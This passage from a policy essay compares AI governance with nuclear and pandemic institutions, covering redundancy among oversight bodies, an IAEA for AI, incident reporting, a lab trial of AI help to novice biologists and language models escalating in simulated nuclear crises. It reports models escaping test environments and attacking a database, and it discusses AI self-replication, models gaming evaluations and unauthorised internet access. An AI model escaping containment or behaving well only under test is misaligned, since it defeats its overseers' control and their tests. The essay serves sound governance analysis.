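where *r* is the worker's aversion to risk, α the reward per unit of measured performance and σ² the variance of the measurement error. With *r* = 2 and the other two equal to 1, the cost is 1. If two workers share the task, each still needs the full rate α to make the effort worthwhile, so the cost doubles to 2 and no extra work gets done. In this model, it is therefore never best to make two people jointly responsible for a task. The employer should also give the hard-to-measure tasks to one worker and the easy ones to the other, even if the two are identical.

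Taken literally, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would group tasks by how easily they can be measured rather than by risk. One bureau would handle uranium accounts, vaccine inventories and chip counts, and another would handle Iranian intentions, engineered viruses and deceptive models. That would be a poor division, because someone who checks uranium accounts learns things that help in judging intentions. Holmstrom and Milgrom deliberately left such complementarities out. Their model still supports the more modest advice that each task should have one owner and that no manager should have to trade a measurable task against an unmeasurable one. A single body could follow this advice only by giving each division its own protected budget, in which case the merger would change little. Shared assessment is easier to reconcile with the advice, provided that someone in particular is responsible for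 writing the assessment.

### Overlap as insurance

Martin Landau, a political scientist, came close to the opposite conclusion about shared tasks. His 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, opens with an airliner that landed safely with a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. He thought administrators who remove every duplicate take the same protection away from government. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the military procurement blog Acquisition Talk, quotes his main argument, which rests on a result by the mathematician John von Neumann. With enough redundancy, a system can be more reliable than any of its parts, and its reliability grows geometrically while the number of parts grows only arithmetically.

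If each body misses a dangerous outbreak 10% of the time and they fail independently, two bodies will both miss it 1% of the time, and three 0.1%. Overlap also exposes mistakes. *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (Acquisition Talk, 2021) quotes Landau's warning that an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. If a lone AI institute passed every model it tested, outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was right each time or missing everything.

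Three siloed agencies do not provide this insurance, because nuclear inspectors will not catch an outbreak that the health agency misses. Blanken and Lepore, in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, distinguish true redundancy from several arrangements that resemble it, such as expanded capacity. Landau's argument supports having two bodies watch the *same* danger, such as two institutes in different countries that test the same model, two laboratory networks that look for the same new viruses, or two kinds of sensor that must agree before officers report a missile launch. It counts equally against a merger that removes duplicates and silos that never overlap. It favours standing links between bodies whose work partly overlaps.

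The conflict with Holmstrom and Milgrom arises because their model assumes that two workers' efforts add up, so a second worker brings more hours but no independent chance of noticing what the first missed. That assumption is reasonable for stocking a warehouse with masks, where one owner is best, but poor for searching an AI system for signs of deception.

Landau's arithmetic holds only if failures are independent. A NASA paper, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, explains that no amount of redundancy can make failure less likely than a cause that disables every part at once. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model recognises tests in general and behaves well in all of them. Two institutes that would otherwise both miss a problem 1% of the time would then both miss it about 3% of the time. A third institute would reduce this to about 2.1%, and a hundred more could not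 reduce it below 2%.

People also behave differently when they know someone else is watching. After the September 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan argued that extra guards could make a plant less secure. He gave three reasons: more guards can mean more chances of a shared error, each guard may leave the work to the others, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three reasons, including shared error. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn agreed that planners should think carefully about numbers, but replied that Sagan had not ruled out a substantial benefit from more guards.

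Rivalry seems to help keep overseers alert. According to a paper from the Cato Institute (2013), the US Navy and Air Force disparaged each other's nuclear weapons until competition between them faded in the 1960s. Closer links between oversight bodies therefore have a drawback. AI institutes that agree on one set of tests can compare results more easily, but they are also more likely to miss the same problems.

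Overlap also does not necessarily appear where a failure would be worst. Michael Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), attributes much of the overlap in the United States to congressional committees protecting their own jurisdictions. More than a dozen federal agencies shared responsibility for food safety, and eighty-two programmes aimed to improve teacher quality.

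### Many centres

Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize in economics for her research on how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. She favoured *polycentric* governance, in which many decision-making bodies, large and small, act on the same problem with real independence. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, summarise her 2010 argument that local and national efforts can start to work without waiting for a global agreement, and that people can try different policies and copy the ones that succeed.

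American AI law is already somewhat decentralized, since California, New York and Illinois differ on reporting deadlines and audits. In a few years, legislators elsewhere could compare the results. For pandemics, one city might test its sewage for new viruses while another tests air passengers, and a third could adopt whichever method finds outbreaks sooner. Latin American governments agreed to keep their region free of nuclear weapons without waiting for the superpowers to disarm.

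But people can learn from failed experiments only if they survive them. It is reasonable to try out several reporting deadlines, but not several procedures for launching missiles. One careless centre can also undo the work of the rest, since a virus that escapes from the least careful laboratory will reach the countries with the strictest ones. Polycentric governance of these risks therefore needs standing links between centres, with common minimum rules and a way to exchange results. Cihon and colleagues doubt that such links will always form by themselves. A few states and companies control most of the computing power and expertise in AI, and they can choose whichever forum suits them.

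### What other treaties suggest

Cihon and colleagues asked whether one international body should govern AI, and looked for answers in the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. They did not consider governing AI together with nuclear weapons and disease, but the drawbacks they describe would probably grow with the number of subjects a body covered.

A central body can have more authority than separate ones. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with its rules. Environmental treaties have no comparable central body and sometimes work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to adopt hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took decades to correct this with an amendment. A central body can also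 save money. Separate bodies each have to hire scarce machine-learning experts, and poorer countries and charities cannot afford to send people to all their meetings.

However, central bodies are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a cut of 38%. A parable in Simon's 1962 paper may explain part of the difficulty. Two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts while the telephone keeps interrupting them. One loses everything he has assembled each time he puts a watch down. The other builds stable units of ten parts and loses only the unit in his hand. If the chance of an interruption is 1% per part, Simon calculates that the first man needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. The ratio means little for treaties, because diplomats do not start again from nothing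 after every interruption. But a package deal has a similar weakness, as the unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement showed, and a treaty that also covered AI and nuclear weapons would include many more issues that could stall negotiations.

Central bodies can also be brittle, as Cihon and colleagues put it. A lobbyist has only one organisation to win over, and the public failure of a flagship institution could discredit better proposals for years. Fragmentation does not reliably prevent capture, though, because powerful actors are best able to send representatives to every body. A central body also tends to face a choice between strict rules and wide membership, because some states will not accept strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement chose wide membership, keeping legal obligations weak so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

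Cihon and colleagues conclude that design matters more than the degree of centralisation, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation because it would be hard to replace. They recommend watching whether existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate, and move to fill gaps. This approach is sensible for a slow problem but less reassuring if the first clear sign of a gap would be a catastrophe.

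### When a merger would be worth it

Opponents of a merger can combine these theories into a strong case. A director who spent thirty years working on reactors will struggle to judge a dispute about viruses or language models. If something goes wrong, each division can blame another. A hostile minister or a budget cut can weaken protection against all three risks at once. The American departure from the World Health Organization shows how this might happen between countries. If the same organisation had also run nuclear safeguards, a quarrel over Covid-19 could have led its most powerful member to abandon those too.

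The best answer is that nobody is responsible for risks at the boundary between fields. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that AI companies' safety policies treat each hazard separately and lack explicit triggers for cases that cross between them. In one of the paper's examples, a cyberattack disrupts computer systems and compromises biosafety in research laboratories. The security team sees an outage, the biosafety officer sees faulty equipment, and perhaps neither has instructions to call the other. Hiring better specialists would not solve this. Mengesha adds that the gap is likely to persist because preparing for such cases benefits everyone a little, while the burden falls on whoever does the work.

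Mengesha proposes a standing link rather than a merger. A public authority would write a set of crisis scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act and what they would do. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. The scheme is untried, it can cover only scenarios that someone has thought of, and companies have reasons to keep their plans vague. A merger would still leave boundaries between departments, but it would give one person the power to give orders across them.

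An example with invented numbers illustrates when that power is worth its drawbacks. Suppose that separate agencies handle 1,000 ordinary cases a year and miss 1% of them, but miss half of all boundary cases. Linking the agencies distracts their specialists slightly, so they miss 1.1% of ordinary cases but only 20% of boundary cases. Merging them dilutes expertise, so the merged agency misses 2% of ordinary cases but only 10% of boundary cases.

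| Missed cases per year | 2 boundary cases | 20 boundary cases | 200 boundary cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies | 11 | 20 | 110 |
| Linked bodies | 11.4 | 15 | 51 |
| One body | 20.2 | 22 | 40 |

On these figures, links are worth having with four or more boundary cases, while a merger is worthwhile only above 90. If missing a boundary case does ten times as much harm as missing an ordinary one, the threshold for a merger falls to nine. Someone who thinks the worst dangers lie where AI overlaps with biology or nuclear command should therefore be more open to a single body than someone who sees these overlaps as rare complications.

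The quality of the links matters just as much. If linked bodies missed only 12% of boundary cases instead of 20%, and all cases again counted equally, a merger would be worthwhile only if there were more than 450 boundary cases a year. Supporters of a merger therefore have to explain why separate agencies could not work together nearly as well as departments of one agency. They have a good explanation where agencies refuse to share information and a common superior could force them to. A new international organisation would have no such power unless its members granted it some, and governments that refuse to cooperate through links have little reason to grant it.

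## Historical comparison: how far AI resembles nuclear weapons and pandemics

Supporters of international AI governance often cite history as evidence that governments will give real power to an outside body. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson was president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü ran the organisation that inspects chemical weapons. AI resembles nuclear weapons and pandemics only in some respects, and those similarities determine which of the existing rules are worth copying.

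### What 43 works took from the nuclear field

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that combine AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control" or "IAEA". She kept works that drew explicitly on the nuclear field for lessons about governing AI. She excluded works that mentioned the comparison without examining a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or called for existing agreements to cover particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

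Most of the remaining 43 works presumably came from people who thought the comparison worth making, so their number is not evidence that it is sound. Hatz also excluded proposals to extend existing treaties, which include some of the work closest to joint governance. Her review is mainly about whether governments should treat AI *like* nuclear technology.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. Some works study the early development of a powerful technology. The philosopher Toby Ord examined how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project, and concluded that AI developers should not count on a secret lead to give them time for safety work at the end. A second group applies nuclear strategy to rivalry between AI powers. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage deters any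 one power from trying to dominate the rest. A third group proposes international institutions or agreements, often modeled on the IAEA. The fourth concerns domestic safety rules, such as making developers show that a risk is below a set level, as nuclear operators must.

Her central finding is that the comparison can be useful even if the things compared are not closely similar. It provides concepts and examples of failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Kluth borrows such concepts in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*. Rivals who repeatedly face the same dilemma can settle into a stable pattern, as the superpowers did through deterrence. Kluth thinks the AI race is closer to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and either can misjudge when to swerve. These terms clarify the disagreement but don't show which game the companies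 are playing.

"Useful" is a fairly low bar here, since showing that a nuclear policy would fail for AI also counts. Hatz has defended the comparison as a research method, and anyone who wants to copy an institution still has to show that the features that make it work would transfer.

### An IAEA for AI

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, eight days before the Center for AI Safety published its statement. This international authority would oversee only projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Each country would still decide what an AI may say. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then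 put it into law.

Diplomats have since taken up the idea. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) names 18 countries whose leaders or officials endorsed the call. The United States and China are not among them. That week Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about AI did not justify constraining it with new global governance, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that in November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for a framework with independent oversight by the following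 year.

Nuclear inspectors depend on material they can measure. A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of enriched uranium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find 104 kg, the operator has to explain the missing 6 kg.

An agency could keep similar accounts for chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds parallels between advanced chips and nuclear material, because both are expensive and countable and come from a concentrated supply chain. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later check that it is still in the declared data centre. But while they can estimate roughly how many bombs a state could build from its stock of enriched uranium, they can learn much less about what an owner has built from a stock of chips, because the same chips could train a dangerous model or run a harmless one.

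*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would therefore monitor how owners use their chips. With 2025 algorithms, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, which could help inspectors tell the two apart. The drafters don't know how hard it would be to monitor chips running finished models.

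Any computing threshold would also go out of date, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall in the same way. Suppose a treaty covers training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the computing needed for a given capability halves every year. After three years, a developer could reach the same capability with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the limit.

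| What inspection relies on | Nuclear material | AI chips | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Yes | Yes, from few suppliers | No, people can copy them |
| Detectable facilities | Usually: large plants, and traces of fissile material | Partly: big data centres use a lot of power, but chips emit no radiation | No, a copy fits on ordinary drives |
| State ownership | Yes for weapons, often not for power stations | Seldom | Seldom |

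The IAEA already inspects privately run nuclear plants, which weakens the objection that AI is privately owned. It can do this because governments have signed agreements and require the owners to comply. For AI, getting governments to sign such agreements is harder than dealing with private ownership.

The decision to release a model is a more serious difference. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of a few company heads to release AI models. It also cites two experts who see no nuclear counterpart to releasing a powerful capability to the public. Once a company publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), chip controls can no longer stop others from getting the model.

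*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an IAEA for AI could copy "the institutional form without its epistemic foundation", since inspectors can count centrifuges but not capabilities. But Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks verification could become about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. Both could be right about different tasks. Chip counts could show who is able to train a very large model, but someone would still have to test what the model can do.

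Britain and the United States already have institutes that do such testing under voluntary agreements with developers. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, asks why the other 191 states should go without the assurance that these two get. That is a good argument for an international body, even one that does not keep count of chips.

Even good accounts are of no use if inspectors cannot get access. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but military attacks prevented them. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). An AI agency would also depend on consent, which may be why LaRoche and Panda (*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, 2026) consider domestic AI governance more urgent.

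### The Baruch Plan

Governments once debated a much stronger body than the IAEA. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control uranium and hold a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Under his plan, no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. The plan failed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

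Researchers disagree about what to learn from this. Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and warn that AI proposals which lock in one country's lead will look just as unfair. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame early Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. A fairer plan might have succeeded if unfairness was the main problem, but perhaps no plan would have if the main problem was distrust. Zaidi and Dafoe recognise that a single case can't separate these explanations.

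The warning about fairness seems to apply to AI. AsiaOne reported that at the Security Council in September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote open-source models. Beijing could easily see a treaty that froze today's distribution of chips as a new Baruch Plan.

More modest agreements came later. The IAEA opened in 1957 with far weaker powers than Baruch had wanted. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and stood to gain from stopping the spread of weapons. Waiting had a downside, since three countries already had nuclear weapons by 1957. But Baruch's proposed authority would have covered only one technology, and one rival's refusal was enough to block it.

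### What AI shares with an outbreak

Pandemics resemble AI in a different way, because the harm can spread by itself. Epidemiologists measure spread by the reproduction number *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects. If *R* is 2, one case leads to an average of 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If *R* is 0.9, that average is 0.35, and the outbreak dies out.

An AI system that could copy itself to new machines faster than people deleted it would also have an *R* above 1. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) quotes a similar proposed test of whether "dangerous dynamics decay faster than they propagate". Researchers have far too few cases to estimate such a number for AI. The comparison is also loose because a virus can multiply in almost any human body, whereas a large model needs expensive chips, so data-centre operators could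 block its spread. But a capable AI agent might search for gaps in a quarantine, which a virus doesn't do.

Early warning is harder for AI. Laboratories in two countries can sequence a virus and confirm that they have found the same one, but AI developers have no comparable test and no agreed definition of an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of their training environment during an exercise and attacked a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted for days before Hugging Face raised the alarm, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. A warning system should therefore also take reports from victims, much as health agencies take reports from local doctors. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) borrows from nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, but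 covers AI systems only after deployment. The proposed regime might have missed the Hugging Face attack, which began during a developer's exercise.

Governments and companies also have similar reasons not to report problems. Chinese officials concealed the extent of the SARS outbreak in early 2003. When South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in 2021, other countries banned travel from the region within days. An AI company that reports an incident risks losing customers and being sued.

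Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million, and staying silent would carry a 50% chance of being caught. Silence is then cheaper unless getting caught would cost more than $40 million. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so most of the deterrence has to come from the threat of lawsuits and a ruined reputation. Whistleblower protection helps by raising the chance of discovery. It probably matters more for AI than for disease, because a large outbreak eventually fills hospitals, while a near miss at an AI lab may leave no trace outside the lab.

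### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, instead compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society because people and organisations adapted slowly. They argue that much of the harm from AI depends on how people use it. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, so email filters may be a better place to stop fraud than the model itself. They would rather make society resilient than restrict who can have powerful models, because they think such restrictions are hard to enforce and tend to concentrate power.

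On this view, medical regulators should govern medical AI and bank regulators should govern AI that approves loans. An IAEA for AI would make little sense, because nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology and AI has uses throughout the economy.

The Hugging Face attack does not fit easily into this scheme. No hospital or bank was using the models, so no regulator of a particular use was responsible for them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported similar incidents, in which advanced models left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language version of an article in that magazine. In October 2026 about 400 scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of incidents, Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee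 advanced AI* (2026) noted. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these incidents have not yet caused large-scale damage and that better computer security would deal with them. But only the developer can contain a model during testing, so some rules have to apply to developers whatever the model's eventual use.

The argument from slow adoption is also weaker for attackers, because a hacker can start using a new AI system the same day, even if a hospital needs years to approve it. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that security teams have already documented hostile states using frontier models to automate cyberattacks. Defenders can use AI too, but a hospital with old software will still be slow to adopt it.

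In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) proposes governing most uses of AI with ordinary standards, audits and liability, and reserving capability thresholds and staged deployment for extreme risks. He also suggests tests for whether AI still behaves like earlier technologies, including whether audits and incident reports reduce harm faster than new harm appears. After the incidents of 2026, that is an open question for the most capable models, but Narayanan and Kapoor's approach still looks sensible for everyday uses.

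People who think AI is unlike nuclear weapons may have more reason to want AI governance linked to biological and nuclear governance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes AI as a general-purpose capability that is entering biological research, cyber operations and nuclear stability. If governments regulate AI use by use, biological and nuclear regulators will each have to oversee it in their own fields, and will need help from AI specialists. The comparison with nuclear weapons, by contrast, tends to favour a separate AI inspectorate.

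### Borrowing a deadline

Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) draws on several fields without combining them. The Mumbai think tank launched this proposal for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks in Geneva in July 2026. The proposal covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of human control, but only where AI is involved. ICT4Peace explains in *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) that the compact would set minimum safeguards but not create a central regulator. At the launch, Greminger called it "a rather light form of regulation" (*Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*, 2026).

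According to Founding Fuel, the compact would begin with an accord against AI systems that enable weapons of mass destruction or could permanently escape human control. States would add common risk standards, an exchange for reports of incidents and near misses, and an international insurance facility. The developer and an independent overseer would both have to approve the most dangerous scientific models, a "two-key" rule similar to the requirement that two officers act together to launch a nuclear missile.

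The proposal also includes a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting serious incidents. GCSP says this would match practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health, but it does so only roughly. European aviation rules do set a 72-hour deadline. The WHO's 24-hour deadline begins after an assessment that may take 48 hours, so the total is also 72. But American nuclear plants must telephone their regulator within eight hours of many kinds of event, and sometimes within one. When the clock starts may matter more than how long the deadline is. If it starts when the developer learns of an incident, the Hugging Face attack could have gone on for days without starting it.

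The claim that governments are converging also needs qualification. As evidence of convergence, GCSP counts both binding rules elsewhere and an American order of June 2026 that sets up voluntary testing and rejects mandatory licensing. The compact's suggested threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations is at least ten times the European Union's. Governments seem to agree on which dangers are worst, but much less on what developers must do about them.

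Strategic Foresight Group's *Existential Risks* (2026) describes extreme AI risks, global war and the nuclear arms race as interrelated, yet the group chose an agreement that covers only AI. These positions are consistent, because a reporting deadline can work for AI even if the people who enforce it never speak to an aviation regulator. Even a perfect resemblance between AI and nuclear weapons would justify only a separate AI agency modelled on the IAEA. The case for governing the fields together has to rest on where they overlap. The compact covers two of these overlaps: AI in nuclear command and AI that helps someone design a pathogen.

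## Experiments: how AI changes biological and nuclear risk

Experiments can help show whether the three risks are linked, or *coupled*. AI could be coupled to biological and nuclear risk in three ways. Someone could use it to cause harm, for instance to help with the difficult parts of making a virus. It could make an existing system fail, as when officers in a crisis act on bad advice from a language model. Or it could improve defence, perhaps by helping scientists find a treatment sooner. The biological experiments have mostly tested how much AI would help an attacker, while the nuclear ones are mostly about bad advice.

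### Novices in a real laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were beating biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. But a high score does not show that an untrained person could use the model to do laboratory work, which takes hands-on practice as well as knowledge.

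Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest trial of this question so far. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 used the internet without AI. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

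The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. On one of the tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session.

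Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Those with AI lost confidence in it over the weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not always recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. The novices may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what had gone wrong.

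### What the null result leaves open

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than almost anyone had expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). Their forecasts of the success rates came to 12% without AI and 27% with it.

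With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the increase. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI was a hindrance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. These analyses suggest a modest benefit, but the pooled analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because Hong and colleagues chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

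Even if AI helps each person only slightly, it could raise the risk if it leads more people to attempt an attack. Suppose 100 people a year try and each has a 1% chance of success, so that one succeeds on average. If AI leaves that chance unchanged but leads another 200 people to try, the average rises to three. The trial could not measure AI's effect on the number of attempts because Hong and colleagues recruited and paid every participant.

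In other respects the trial was easier than an attacker's work would be. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a complete project. A participant who passed all five tasks would still have been far from making a weapon.

The trial also used old models. Most of it took place before GPT-5 came out, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the best systems. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes newer AI agents that can carry out some biological design work themselves, whereas GPT-4 could only explain how to use the software. GovAI adds that experts can use such agents to try far more designs, so repeating the novice trial with current models would still miss part of the danger.

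Better models may not remove the obstacle that stopped most participants in the laboratory trial, however. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices who had up to 13 hours with AI on tasks they could do entirely at a computer. Some matched or beat experts, and on one test access to AI roughly quadrupled novices' performance. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, the same generation that participants used in the laboratory trial. The difference between the two studies is therefore probably due more to the physical work than to weak models. If so, having robots do the physical work might change the trial's result more than a better model would. GovAI expects that such robotic laboratories may become possible.

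### Anthropic's two thresholds

Developers release new models every few months and cannot run an eight-week laboratory trial for each one, so they rely on computer-based tests, expert opinion and short exercises. Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks.

A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people who have basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, *known* weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a *new* weapon of that kind. Anthropic finds it hard to say with confidence whether Mythos 5.1 reaches CB-1, but treats the model as if it does. The company judges that the model does not reach CB-2.

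The judgement on CB-2 rests partly on sessions in which specialists tried to plan attacks with a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Nobody gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0.

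Anthropic's testers also found that the model offered over-optimistic plans and corrected them only when challenged. People who knew enough to challenge it caught more of its errors. This fits the experience of the novices in the trial and implies that current models help trained biologists more than beginners. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reports that the company has described several real cases and that the people involved were scientific researchers. These cases confirm that some skilled people seek this help, but without a control group they can't show what those people would have achieved without it.

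The CB-2 judgement has become harder to make. Anthropic called the decision "much less clear" than for previous models when it released Mythos 5, and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November 2026 it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which quotes results from an exercise with teams of biologists. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for work done with a slightly older model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

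Mowshowitz also asked what result *would* have crossed the threshold, and doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it mattered. The objection is a good one, because CB-2 has no numerical threshold and the company that decides whether a model has reached it also earns money from selling the model. Outside biologists with no stake in the sale could set the standard in advance, but they would need access to the models and to people who know how to get the best performance from them.

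For CB-1, Anthropic's view that the risk is low now depends on its safeguards, not on the model's lack of ability. Fable 5.2, the version anyone can buy, blocks most biology research tasks. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Safeguards can fail for mundane reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026.

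### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Experiments on nuclear risk have mostly put language models in the place of national leaders or their advisers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reviews work from 2024. Rivera and colleagues let models run invented countries, and most of the models escalated, often without warning and in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options, and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts facing the same choices.

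*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer game. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each led one of two nuclear superpowers through 21 crises, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose one, which could be different. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident or a disobeyed order, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was unintended.

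| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened or launched a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides when it played a copy of itself, so 7% is a single case. Simulated accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, though it had already chosen drastic actions. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in its one case.

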